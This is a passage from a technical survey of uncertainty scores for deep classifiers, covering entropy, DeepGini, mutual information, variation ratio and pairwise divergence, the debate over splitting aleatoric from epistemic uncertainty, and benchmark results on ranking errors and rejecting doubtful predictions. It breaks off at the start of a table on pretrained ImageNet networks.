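The gap between the top two probabilities distinguishes these cases. *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2020) calls this gap the prediction confidence score and uses it as a stand-in for the distance to the boundary between the two leading classes. One minus the gap is 0.8 for the prediction with one strong rival and 0.41 for the one with forty weak rivals. This measure ranges from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 whenever the top two classes tie. However, it ignores every class below second place. The prediction (0.46, 0.18, 0.18,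 0.18) scores 0.72, less than the 0.8 for (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), even though its label has a 54% chance of being wrong, compared with 40%.

Entropy takes all classes into account and ranges from 0 to $\log C$ for $C$ classes. It is high when the probability is spread over many classes, but a long tail of tiny probabilities can inflate it. Suppose a classifier with 1,001 classes gives 0.9 to one class and 0.0001 to each of the others. The entropy is 1.02 nats, of which the tail contributes 0.92. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so entropy ranks the 90% prediction as more uncertain than the even split.

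The last score, one minus the sum of squared probabilities, is called DeepGini in software testing. It is the chance that two labels drawn independently from the predicted probabilities differ, and it ranges from 0 to $1-1/C$. Squaring reduces the effect of small probabilities, so the 90% prediction scores 0.19 and the even split scores 0.5, correctly ranking the even split as more uncertain. Many small probabilities together can still reverse the order in closer cases. For example, a top probability of 0.65 with thirty-five other classes at 0.01 scores 0.57, while 0.6 with one other class at 0.4 scores 0.48, although the first label is more likely to be right.

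Feng and colleagues, who proposed DeepGini, valued it mainly because it has a single maximum, at equal probabilities for all classes. They preferred it to entropy because its formula is simpler, but they did not compare the two in experiments. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, point out that one minus the top probability also has this single maximum, so the property gives no reason to prefer DeepGini to that simpler score.

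With two classes, all four scores rank inputs the same way. If the top probability is $q$, the scores are $1-q$, $2(1-q)$, the entropy of $(q, 1-q)$ and $2q(1-q)$, and all of them fall as $q$ rises from 0.5 to 1. This is consistent with Weiss and Tonella's results on film reviews labelled positive or negative, where the four scores did equally well at putting misclassified reviews first.

None of these scores can reveal disagreement between members. With several members, a user can apply the formulas to the averaged prediction, but the result mixes disagreement with ambiguity.

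### Predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information

The mutual information from the previous section is predictive entropy, $H(\bar{p})$, minus expected entropy, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}H(p_i)$, where $H$ is the entropy of a probability vector. Each of the two can also be used as a score on its own.

Predictive entropy and expected entropy both range from 0 to $\log C$ for $C$ classes. Smith and Gal note that mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so low predictive entropy guarantees low mutual information. Mutual information also cannot exceed $\log T$ for $T$ members. With five members it is at most 1.61 nats, while predictive entropy over ten classes can reach 2.30 nats.

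Predictive entropy is high if the members are individually unsure or if they contradict each other. A familiar but badly written digit that could be a 1 or a 7 therefore also scores high, which makes predictive entropy a poor detector of unfamiliar inputs. Expected entropy is high only if the members are individually unsure. It is close to zero when half of the members are certain of one class and the other half are certain of another, so it misses their disagreement. Mutual information is high in that case, and it is zero for the badly written digit if the members agree on its class probabilities.

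Mutual information also measures how much we expect to learn about the network's weights from being told the true label. Suppose one of two trained networks has the right probabilities, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The uncertainty about which one is right is $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats. For a certain image, the first network predicts probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for classes A, B and C, and the second predicts (0.01, 0.98, 0.01).

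If the true label is A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first network from 0.5 to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.01), or 0.990, and the uncertainty about the network falls from 0.693 to 0.056 nats. Label B has the same effect in favour of the second network. Label C has probability 0.01 under both networks, so it leaves the uncertainty unchanged. The averaged prediction gives A and B a combined probability of 0.99 and C a probability of 0.01. The expected remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.99 × 0.056 + 0.01 × 0.693 = 0.063 nats, and the expected gain is 0.693 − 0.063 = 0.630. The entropy formula gives the same result, since the predictive entropy (0.742) minus the expected entropy (0.112) is also 0.630.

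If both networks instead predict (0.50, 0.48, 0.02), each label has the same probability under both. Learning the label then gives no evidence for one network over the other, so the expected gain is zero. That may be a good reason not to pay an expert to label the image, but it would mislead a user deciding which predictions to trust, since a label with probability 0.50 is wrong half of the time.

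The expected gain also covers only the possibilities that the members represent. If every member classifies an image of a teapot as the digit 8 with probability 0.99, mutual information is zero.

When summed over the classes, the variance split from the previous section has the same form as the entropy split, with DeepGini in place of entropy. The DeepGini score of the averaged prediction minus the members' average DeepGini score equals the summed variance.

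### Counting votes

The variation ratio discards the probabilities and keeps only each member's top class. If $n_c$ members have $c$ as their top class, it is

$$V = 1-\frac{1}{T}\max_c n_c$$

The variation ratio is the share of ensemble members that disagree with the most common label. Its minimum is 0, when the vote is unanimous, and its maximum is $1-1/C$ if the votes can divide evenly among the $C$ classes. With five members, the only possible values are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

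The variation ratio does not reflect how sure each member is, so it can be zero even when the members' probabilities differ widely. The members (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) have a variation ratio of 0 because both vote for the first class, although one is nearly undecided and the other nearly certain. The members (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) almost agree but vote for different classes, so their variation ratio is 0.5, the highest value for two classes. Mean variance and mutual information are both higher for the first pair. Mean variance is 0.058 for the first pair and 0.0001 for the second, and mutual information is 0.188 nats for the first and 0.0002 nats for the second.

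Two other scores have nearly the same name as the variation ratio. Zhang and colleagues also compute the fraction of dropout passes that disagree with the original network, which runs with all its units on. If six of ten passes choose A, four choose B and the original network chose B, the ordinary variation ratio is 0.4 and this variant is 0.6. The variant reaches 1 when every pass contradicts the label the user receives. In another version, each member's vote is a label drawn at random from its probabilities, instead of its top class. With many members, that score approaches one minus the top averaged probability, so it is high on ambiguous inputs even when the members agree perfectly.

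### Divergence between members

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability vectors:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{j=1}^{C}p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

It is the extra log loss that a forecaster expects from predicting $q$ when the labels actually follow $p$. It is zero if the two are equal. Averaging it over all ordered pairs of members, including each member paired with itself, gives the expected pairwise divergence:

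$$K=\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}D(p_i\,\|\,p_k)$$

Mutual information has a similar form but compares each member with the averaged prediction instead of with a second member, so $I$ is the average of $D(p_i\,\|\,\bar{p})$. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) argues that this treats the average as if it were the true distribution, whereas in Bayesian reasoning any of the possible models could be the true one, and perhaps none of them predicts the average. In the worked example, the two networks' predictions average to (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), which neither network predicts. The paper therefore compares the models with each other directly.

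The objection is weaker if the average is treated as the forecast rather than as the truth. Mutual information is then the reduction in log loss from knowing which member is right, which matters to someone who predicts with the ensemble's average. The pairwise score is the expected extra loss from predicting with one random member when another is right, which suits someone who will deploy only one of the networks. If the user has already chosen that network, Schweighofer and colleagues have a version of the score that keeps $p_i$ fixed and averages only over $k$.

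The pairwise score $K$ is never smaller than mutual information. The difference is the average of $D(\bar{p}\,\|\,p_i)$, which *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) introduced as reverse mutual information. That paper claims that only mutual information cleanly separates total uncertainty from uncertainty in the data. Schweighofer and colleagues call the claim mistaken, because expected entropy plus $K$ also equals a meaningful total, the average cross-entropy between pairs of members. Their equation is correct, but this total is no longer the entropy of any prediction. For the two opposed networks it is 0.112 + 2.224 = 2.336 nats, more than twice the maximum entropy for three classes, 1.099 nats.

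The pairwise score has no upper limit, and a single tiny probability can dominate it. For the members (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.949, 0.05, 0.001), $K$ is 0.049. If the second member's probability for the last class falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, and the difference goes to the first class, $K$ nearly triples to 0.136, while mutual information rises only from 0.016 to 0.018. If that probability fell to zero, $K$ would be infinite. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* lists, among other alternatives, a pairwise score built on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both members of a pair with the midpoint between them and so cannot exceed $\log 2$.

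### Four inputs compared

The table gives all of these scores for four inputs, with two members and three classes. Scores that need only one prediction use the first member's. Entropies and divergences are in nats.

| | Clear, members agree | Ambiguous, members agree | Members confident but opposed | Members differ on a rare class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) |
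| Second member | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | (0.949, 0.05, 0.001) |
| One minus top probability | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| One minus gap | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Entropy | 0.112 | 0.777 | 0.112 | 0.394 |
| DeepGini | 0.039 | 0.519 | 0.039 | 0.185 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.112 | 0.777 | 0.742 | 0.316 |
| Expected entropy | 0.112 | 0.777 | 0.112 | 0.300 |
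| Mutual information | 0 | 0 | 0.630 | 0.016 |
| Variation ratio | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expected pairwise divergence | 0 | 0 | 2.224 | 0.049 |
| Mean variance | 0 | 0 | 0.157 | 0.0004 |

Predictive entropy is almost the same for the ambiguous input (0.777) and the opposed one (0.742), although the members agree on the first and contradict each other on the second. Mutual information reverses the ranking, with 0 for the ambiguous input and 0.630 for the opposed one. A user who can send only the more uncertain image to an expert would therefore send a different one depending on which score they use.

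The four single-prediction scores and expected entropy are the same for the opposed input as for the clear one, because each member is equally sure of its label on both and these scores don't depend on whether the members' labels agree. The scores based on disagreement don't distinguish the ambiguous input from the clear one, because they are zero for both.

On the last input, both members predict class A, so the variation ratio is zero, but they assign class C probabilities of 5% and 0.1%, a fifty-fold difference. Mean variance is about 390 times smaller than for the opposed input, while mutual information is only about 40 times smaller, consistent with the different weights they give to improbable classes. The single-prediction scores depend on which member is used, since entropy is 0.394 for the first and 0.206 for the second.

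No single row separates all four inputs by kind of doubt, but predictive entropy and mutual information together separate them better. The clear input has low predictive entropy and zero mutual information, the ambiguous input has high predictive entropy and zero mutual information, and the opposed input has high values of both.

### Which scores can guide training

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Dong (2023), in *Generalized Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks*, gives the basic rule as

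$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. For a score to work as a term in the loss, a small change in the weights must change the score, at a rate that the computer can calculate. The formulas show which scores qualify.

Entropy, DeepGini, predictive entropy, expected entropy, mutual information, expected pairwise divergence and mean variance have a well-defined slope everywhere, because they consist of sums, products and logarithms of softmax probabilities, which are always positive in exact arithmetic. One minus the top probability and the gap between the top two probabilities have a kink wherever two classes tie for a rank that the formula uses. These ties seldom cause trouble, because software can use one of the possible slopes, as it does for a ReLU unit at zero.

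The variation ratio can't guide gradient descent because its slope is zero except where a member's vote flips, and there the score jumps. For example, moving a member from (0.60, 0.40) to (0.55, 0.45) leaves its vote, and therefore the score, unchanged. One minus the top averaged probability is a smooth substitute, but it again fails to separate disagreement from ambiguity. The variation ratio can still be used to choose which inputs to train on, since ranking inputs doesn't require a slope.

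Scores with nonzero gradients can still differ greatly in the size of those gradients. For the opposed input, mutual information is 0.630, close to its maximum of 0.693 for two members. If the second member's logit for its preferred class rises slightly, mutual information grows at a rate of only 0.026 per unit of logit, while the pairwise divergence grows at 0.276, about ten times as fast. A loss term that penalises disagreement between confident members therefore has a stronger gradient if it uses the pairwise divergence. Using the pairwise divergence to reward disagreement is riskier, because the reward has no upper limit and could come to outweigh the classification loss.

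Mean variance, expected entropy, mutual information, the variation ratio and the pairwise divergence are useful only with several members. With one member, expected entropy and predictive entropy both equal the ordinary entropy, and the other four measures are zero. Using the five measures during training therefore requires running $T$ forward passes for each input and computing gradients through all of them. Networks in a deep ensemble normally train separately, but a loss that includes their disagreement would require them to train together, or at least to exchange predictions. The four single-prediction scores need only the forward pass that training already performs.

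## Whether disagreement measures the model's own doubt

The argument for scores such as mean variance and mutual information is that the members are a sample of the many weight settings that fit the training data about equally well. These settings can differ in their predictions only where data are scarce, so the members' spread for an input reflects epistemic uncertainty, which is how far the data leave the prediction undetermined.

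*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) argues in Bayesian terms that epistemic uncertainty is higher when the posterior over models is less concentrated. It also explains why the average of the members' entropies counts as aleatoric. If we knew which model was true, we would have nothing left to learn about the probabilities, so any entropy in that model's prediction would have to come from noise in the data. Since we don't know which model is true, we average this entropy over the posterior.

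Disagreement among ensemble members may not measure the model's own uncertainty. The members may be a poor sample of the models that fit the data, or they may agree even where data are scarce. Even if the sample is perfect, its spread may measure something other than ignorance.

### Splitting the total in two

If the spread is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, the remainder should be the aleatoric part. Entropy and variance both have an exact sum of this kind. Predictive entropy equals expected entropy plus mutual information, by the definition of mutual information. For variance, adding up the split for each class gives

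$$\sum_{j=1}^{C}\bar{p}_j(1-\bar{p}_j) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{C}p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}) + \sum_{j=1}^{C}\sigma_j^2$$

The left side is the total variance of the label. On the right, the first term is the expected variance within a member, and the second is the summed variance between members. If two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the variance split is 0.5 = 0.18 + 0.32 and the entropy split is 0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368 nats. The epistemic share is 64% by variance and 53% by entropy.

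Both equations hold for any set of probability vectors, so they can't show that the two parts are named correctly. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* justifies the names using a forecaster's expected loss. If two members give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and she knows only that each is equally likely to be right, her best forecast is 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.5 over both classes. Knowing which member was right would lower this to 0.18, so her ignorance adds 0.32 to her expected error. With log loss, the same steps give the entropy split.

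This defence assumes that one of the members is right. If all of them are wrong, the forecaster's real loss can be much larger than 0.5, and neither part of the split includes the excess.

### Ambiguous digits and blended digits

Smith and Gal tested on MNIST whether the entropy split separates the two sources of doubt. They made two kinds of ambiguous images, one similar to the training data and one unlike it, by moving gradually from one digit to another. For the familiar kind, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Moving from one digit's code to the other's and decoding along the way gives natural-looking shapes that pass through an ambiguous stage. For the unfamiliar kind, they averaged the pixels of the two digits, which gives overlaid digits that no one would write by hand.

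The predictive entropy of a dropout network rose along both paths wherever the label was ambiguous. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the decoded path but peaked clearly in the middle of the pixel blend. Smith and Gal then tested 3,000 random images halfway between digits of different classes. Mutual information had very different distributions for the decoded and blended images, while entropy could not separate them.

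This is what the argument predicts, provided that the decoded images resemble the training data, as Smith and Gal assume. The result also depends on how one obtains the members. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), Wimmer, Sale and colleagues trained networks to tell upright rectangles from flat ones, then showed them shapes increasingly close to a square. With an ensemble of ten networks, the ambiguity appeared mainly as aleatoric uncertainty, roughly as expected. When they instead used the Laplace approximation, which draws the members from a normal distribution around the weights of one trained network, most of the uncertainty about near-squares appeared as epistemic. A user would conclude from the ensemble that the shapes are ambiguous, but from the Laplace members that the network needs more training data.

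Wimmer and colleagues also showed the networks random polygons, a shape absent from training. The Laplace members split the uncertainty more sensibly, because almost all of their added uncertainty was epistemic, whereas the ensemble's expected entropy rose along with its mutual information. The Laplace members' total uncertainty was about five times higher than the ensemble's.

### Agreement far from the data

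The argument also requires the members to disagree on all inputs far from the training data, and Smith and Gal found that dropout passes often don't. They trained an autoencoder with a two-number code, so each point on a flat map corresponds to an image, and computed both scores across the map. Between the clusters of familiar digits, predictive entropy was high and mutual information was low, as they should be for ambiguous digits. Further out, the map had holes where the passes agreed on confident predictions for meaningless shapes, one of which the network classified as a 2. In other distant regions, predictive entropy was high and mutual information was low. The passes there all gave similarly uncertain predictions, so the split attributes the uncertainty to noise when it comes from a lack of training data.

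Smith and Gal trace the holes to the way dropout approximates the posterior. The fit minimises a KL divergence that heavily penalises giving weight to network settings that are improbable under the posterior but hardly penalises leaving out probable ones, so it tends to settle around a single solution. Pooling the passes of several dropout networks, each trained from a different random start, removed some of the holes. But Smith and Gal warn that even the pooled passes represent the posterior well only if it consists of many separate peaks of about equal weight and training reaches each peak about equally often.

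Separately trained networks can also agree too much. Wimmer and colleagues used ensembles of ten networks and small images, and found very low mutual information in most of their experiments. It mostly stayed low even when they cut the training set to as little as 1% of the available images and accuracy was poor. It also stayed low when they reduced the images to 3 × 3 pixels and accuracy collapsed. The result for small training sets is stronger evidence against mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because more images would have helped there. Reducing a digit to nine pixels removes information that more training can't restore, so a high aleatoric share is reasonable in that case.

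If no setting of the weights gives the true probabilities, adding ensemble members would not help. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the best available model, so the members come to agree on predictions that are still wrong. Wimmer and colleagues count this limitation as another source of epistemic uncertainty and note that researchers often leave it out because it is hard to treat formally.

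### The case of total ignorance

Suppose now that the sample of models is perfect, and consider a two-class problem in which the posterior gives equal weight to every probability $\theta$ of the first class between 0 and 1. This flat distribution is the usual way to represent knowing nothing. The averaged prediction is 0.5, so predictive entropy is $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats. Expected entropy is

$$\int_0^1\bigl[-\theta\log\theta-(1-\theta)\log(1-\theta)\bigr]\,d\theta = \frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{4} = 0.5$$

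which leaves 0.193 nats of mutual information. The split therefore attributes 72% of the uncertainty to noise in the data, although there have been no data from which to learn whether any noise exists.

Wimmer and colleagues use this case to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of epistemic uncertainty. It reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats when the posterior allows only $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$. Yet someone with that posterior knows a great deal, namely that the label is fully determined and that a single example would reveal it. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

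Whether the 0.5 nats of supposed noise is a mistake depends on what the flat distribution represents. If a factory makes coins of every possible bias in equal numbers, the average noise across its coins really is 0.5 nats, and the split is correct. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's origin would use the same flat distribution, but can say only that the noise lies between 0 and 0.693 nats. Wimmer and colleagues regard this as a limitation of probability, since one distribution has to represent two different states of knowledge. They suggest considering richer representations, such as sets of probability distributions, but acknowledge that these don't necessarily make the two kinds of uncertainty easier to separate.

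They also doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before any data arrive, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both are measured on the same scale, their difference is zero, so the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is zero even when the problem is noisy. The difference could at best be a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty, and this bound rises towards the true value as training data accumulate.

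Wimmer and colleagues trained on growing portions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, from 1% of the images to all of them, using both ensembles and the Laplace approximation. In three of the four combinations of dataset and method, expected entropy, which is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty, started high and fell as the training set grew. The images were of the same kind throughout, so their noise cannot have fallen. Expected entropy therefore included at least some uncertainty that more data removed, which is epistemic by definition.

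### What variance repairs

The critics put their expectations into a list of properties that any measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. For the two main candidates, the results are as follows:

| Required property | Mutual information | Summed variance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero only if all members are identical | Yes | Yes |
| Largest when every prediction is equally plausible | No | No |
| Rises when members spread out around the same average | Yes | Yes |
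| Unchanged when all members shift by the same amount | No | Yes |

Mutual information has the property in the third row. Entropy is concave, so spreading the members around a fixed average lowers expected entropy and leaves predictive entropy unchanged, and mutual information must rise. Wimmer and colleagues originally claimed that mutual information lacks this property too, but their example compares a posterior split between 0.45 and 0.95 with the flat one. These have different averages, 0.7 and 0.5, so the property doesn't apply to them. Sale and colleagues, a group that includes Wimmer, later wrote that the claim seems to be incorrect.

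The formal advantage of variance is therefore that it does not change when all members shift together. It barely improves the case of total ignorance, where the variance split is 1/2 = 1/3 + 1/6, so two thirds of the uncertainty still counts as noise. Wimmer and colleagues also object that predictive entropy is the same for the flat posterior as for the one that allows only 0 and 1, although the second reflects much more knowledge. The same objection applies to the total variance of the label, which also depends only on the averaged prediction.

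Computing uncertainty separately for each class has a more practical benefit, because it can show which classes need more labelled data. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* gives an example using an ensemble trained on body scans of patients with lung cancer, lymphoma or melanoma, and of people without tumours. For one scan, aleatoric uncertainty was low and epistemic uncertainty negligible for melanoma, while both were high for lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could ask its experts to label more scans of those two diseases only, whereas from a single overall score it would have concluded that every class needed more labels. The example is a single chosen image, and the paper does not test whether the extra labels would have improved the classifier.

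### What mutual information estimates

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that the confusion starts with the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", because researchers use each for several different quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to the randomness of the process that produced the training labels, the randomness of the test labels, the predictive entropy that would remain after unlimited training data, or the expected entropy of the current members. "Epistemic" can refer to the fall in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring, uncertainty about the weights, or mutual information. These quantities are equal only in special cases. For example, the weights can be very uncertain when the predictions are not, because many settings of the weights can produce the same predictions.

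One proposal starts from a decision and a loss. It defines a model's uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available decision, calculated with the model's own probabilities. This is entropy under log loss and variance under squared error. The reducible part is the amount by which more training data would lower this expected loss on average. It depends on how the data are collected and how the model learns from them. A particular batch of new data can even increase the uncertainty, for example if it contradicts what the model had learned.

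On this view, mutual information only estimates the reducible part, because it relies on the current members to simulate the future data, and they may do so badly. For example, suppose that the model has the flat distribution over a coin's probability of heads, $\theta$, and that unlimited tosses would reveal $\theta$. If the coin is fair, predictive entropy stays at 0.693 nats and the reduction is zero. If it lands heads 95% of the time, predictive entropy falls to 0.199, a reduction of 0.495. If it always lands heads, the reduction is the full 0.693. The mutual information of 0.193 nats is the average reduction over all possible coins, and can be far from the reduction for the actual coin.

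A single toss lowers the entropy of the distribution over $\theta$ by exactly 0.193 nats, whichever side comes up. In this example, mutual information therefore predicts exactly how much we will learn about the coin from the next label, even though it can be badly wrong about the long run.

Bickford Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with simple models that allow exact Bayesian updating. They trained the models on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations and compared mutual information with both the eventual fall in predictive entropy and the expected gain in knowledge of the parameters from one more observation. Mutual information was closer to the expected gain, and both gaps narrowed with more data. They do not claim that this holds in every setting.

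This partly answers Wimmer and colleagues. As measures of how much one would learn from the next label, 0.193 nats is correct under total ignorance, and 0.693 nats is correct for a coin that has either two heads or two tails. That narrower question matters when choosing which image to label next. Measuring how much remains to be learned requires a different quantity, and deciding whether to trust a prediction requires tests on real labels. Bickford Smith and colleagues insist on such tests because a model's uncertainty depends on its own assumptions, which may be wrong.

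*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shares much of this diagnosis but combines the model's uncertainty and its mismatch with an outside reference in a single measure of risk. Variance and a generalised form of entropy represent the uncertainty, and a bias term represents the mismatch. If every member of an ensemble classifies a teapot as the digit 8, the variance between members is near zero, so the error has to appear in the bias term. This explains the error more clearly, but measuring the bias requires a true label or some other trusted reference, which a user doesn't have for a new input.

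### Whether the two parts separate in practice

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reports that expected entropy and mutual information put images in similar orders, which they should not do if they measure different things. The study covered twelve ways of obtaining a distribution over predictions, including Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them.

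Some correlation would exist even with perfect measures, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data, so networks have less chance to learn about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They got this figure by comparing the networks' epistemic scores with the entropy of the labels that several people gave each image. The estimate is rough because human labels are a noisy measure of ambiguity with many ties, which lowers any correlation with them, and because the epistemic scores came from a decomposition of the same general kind as those under test.

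Two scores that do not share a formula provide better evidence that the overlap is avoidable. The uncertainty score of an ordinary single network had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. The Mahalanobis score was the best of all methods at detecting slightly corrupted photographs, and it was unrelated to disagreement among the human labellers, as a purely epistemic score should be. However, it had an unfair advantage because the method was tuned on corruptions of exactly the severity used in the test, and its lead disappeared at the next severity level. Nearly all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the human labels, so none measured ambiguity precisely.

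Mutual information may add something new even when it correlates highly with expected entropy. Both are close to zero on an easy photograph, where every member is almost certain of the same label, so having many easy photographs in a test set is enough to produce a correlation. Smith and Gal's blended digits suggest that mutual information can distinguish between inputs that are about equally ambiguous. However, Mucsányi and colleagues found that the correlations did not fall much when they added more epistemic uncertainty to the data.

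Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute such results to estimation error, since both scores are estimated from limited data. If so, the scores should separate better as the training set grows. But the networks in the benchmark had already trained to convergence on ImageNet, and their scores still overlapped heavily. Mucsányi and colleagues note that networks trained on few examples might behave differently because they have more left to learn. There is little sign of this in the experiments of Wimmer and colleagues with small training sets, where expected entropy and mutual information mostly fell together as the data grew.

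## How well the scores flag errors and unusual inputs

People use uncertainty scores to rank wrong predictions above right ones, to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and to detect adversarial examples. A score can be good at one task and bad at another. Suppose a digit classifier trained only on sharp images correctly reads a badly blurred 4. A score for catching errors should not flag this prediction, but a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs should flag the image. An adversarial example causes an error but usually looks like an ordinary image to a person.

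### Ranking errors

In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well*, Weiss and Tonella compared scores by how near the top of a list each score ranked the misclassified inputs. They used digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, and repeated each experiment with 100 separately trained networks. Their measure, the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), is one minus the average position of the errors in the list, where 0 is the top and 1 is the bottom. A random order gives 50%.

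The first number in each table cell is for the normal test set, and the second is for the same set with corrupted inputs added, such as blurred images or reviews with typing errors.

| Score (APFD, %) | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus top probability | 98.2 / 88.1 | 86.4 / 72.3 | 70.8 / 68.8 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| One minus gap | 98.2 / 88.6 | 86.3 / 71.8 | 70.6 / 68.5 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
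| Entropy | 98.2 / 87.3 | 86.0 / 72.5 | 71.0 / 69.0 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| DeepGini | 98.2 / 87.8 | 86.4 / 72.4 | 70.9 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| Variation ratio, 200 dropout passes | 97.4 / 90.6 | 83.7 / 73.1 | – | 60.4 / 56.6 |
| Distance from training examples | 92.5 / 69.7 | 76.7 / 71.5 | 61.2 / 57.9 | 66.2 / 65.2 |

APFD depends on the number of errors, because they cannot all come first. If $A$ is the AUROC for separating wrong from right predictions and $e$ is the error rate, then for a large test set

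$$\mathrm{APFD} = A - e\left(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The CIFAR-10 networks were wrong about 31% of the time, so even a perfect ranking would have an APFD of only 85%. For one minus the top probability on the normal test sets, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.99 for digits, 0.90 for clothing, 0.80 for CIFAR-10 and 0.78 for film reviews.

The four single-prediction scores differ by less than half a point on every normal test set, and Weiss and Tonella found no statistically significant difference among them. Monte Carlo dropout did better than all four when the test set included corrupted digits or clothing, but worse on the normal sets and much worse on film reviews. One possible reason is that the variation ratio gives a score of zero to every review for which all passes predict the same class, so it cannot rank those reviews. Dropout was also slower, taking 221 seconds to rank a set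 of digits, compared with about one second for a single-prediction score.

The score in the last row of the table measures unfamiliarity by comparing the network's internal activations for an input with those for the training examples. In all eight comparisons, it was worse at finding errors than every single-prediction score. A related score, which uses the Mahalanobis distance, had an APFD of 56.1% on normal CIFAR-10 images, not far above chance. However, in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, a Mahalanobis score was the best at detecting slightly corrupted photographs. Distance from the training data can therefore help detect unusual images even when it is a poor guide to which images the network misclassifies.

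### Rejecting doubtful predictions

Software that acts on predictions needs a threshold for rejecting uncertain ones, as well as a ranking. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, Weiss and Tonella chose thresholds on held-out images so that the system would wrongly reject about 1%, 5% or 10% of correct predictions. They then measured how many test images the system accepted and how accurate it was on those. They compared single networks, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles of up to 50 networks, and Flipout networks, which draw their weights from learned probability distributions.

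All of these methods raised accuracy by rejecting some images. On CIFAR-10 at the 10% setting, a single network scored by its top probability went from 82% accuracy on all images to 89% on the 83% it accepted. An ensemble scored by its averaged top probability also accepted 83% of images, and its accuracy rose from 86% to 94%. The ensemble was already four points ahead before rejecting any images and finished five points ahead, so most of its advantage came from better predictions rather than from better selection of which ones to reject.

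Weiss and Tonella ranked 15 combinations of network type and score by the harmonic mean of the accuracy on accepted images and the share of images accepted. They tested on digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, with and without corruption. The ensemble's variation ratio had the best average rank, 2.8. Ensemble predictive entropy, dropout mutual information and the single network's top probability had average ranks of 6.1 to 6.2, and ensemble mutual information averaged 7.6. The Flipout networks came last, with average ranks above 12.

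The variation ratio's lead overstates its advantage. Its values come in steps, so its threshold often missed the intended rate of wrong rejections. On corrupted digits at the 10% setting, it accepted 65% of images and was right on 91% of them, while the averaged top probability accepted 46% and was right on 96%. The variation ratio has the higher harmonic mean, but the averaged top probability would better suit a user who wants to avoid errors. On CIFAR-10, where the variation ratio's threshold came close to the target rate, it ranked last of the four ensemble scores.

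The settings mattered less. With about 20 dropout passes or 20 networks, accuracy on accepted images was nearly the same as with many more. The exception was the variation ratio, which needs more passes or networks to give finely spaced scores. Raising the dropout rate to create more disagreement between passes didn't help and eventually made results worse. Rates of 0.2 to 0.3 worked well on all three data sets.

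### Corrupted images and pretrained networks

A threshold chosen on clean images can have a different effect on corrupted ones. At the 10% setting, the single digit network accepted 49% of corrupted digits and classified 96% of those correctly. Since it classified 76% of all corrupted digits correctly, it must have rejected about 38% of its correct predictions, nearly four times the intended 10%.

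For photographs, the reliability of the accepted predictions fell as well. Weiss and Tonella tested eight pretrained EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers, on the thousand classes of ImageNet. The following figures are averages over the eight networks at the 10% setting, with the top probability of a single prediction as the score:

| | Clean photographs | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
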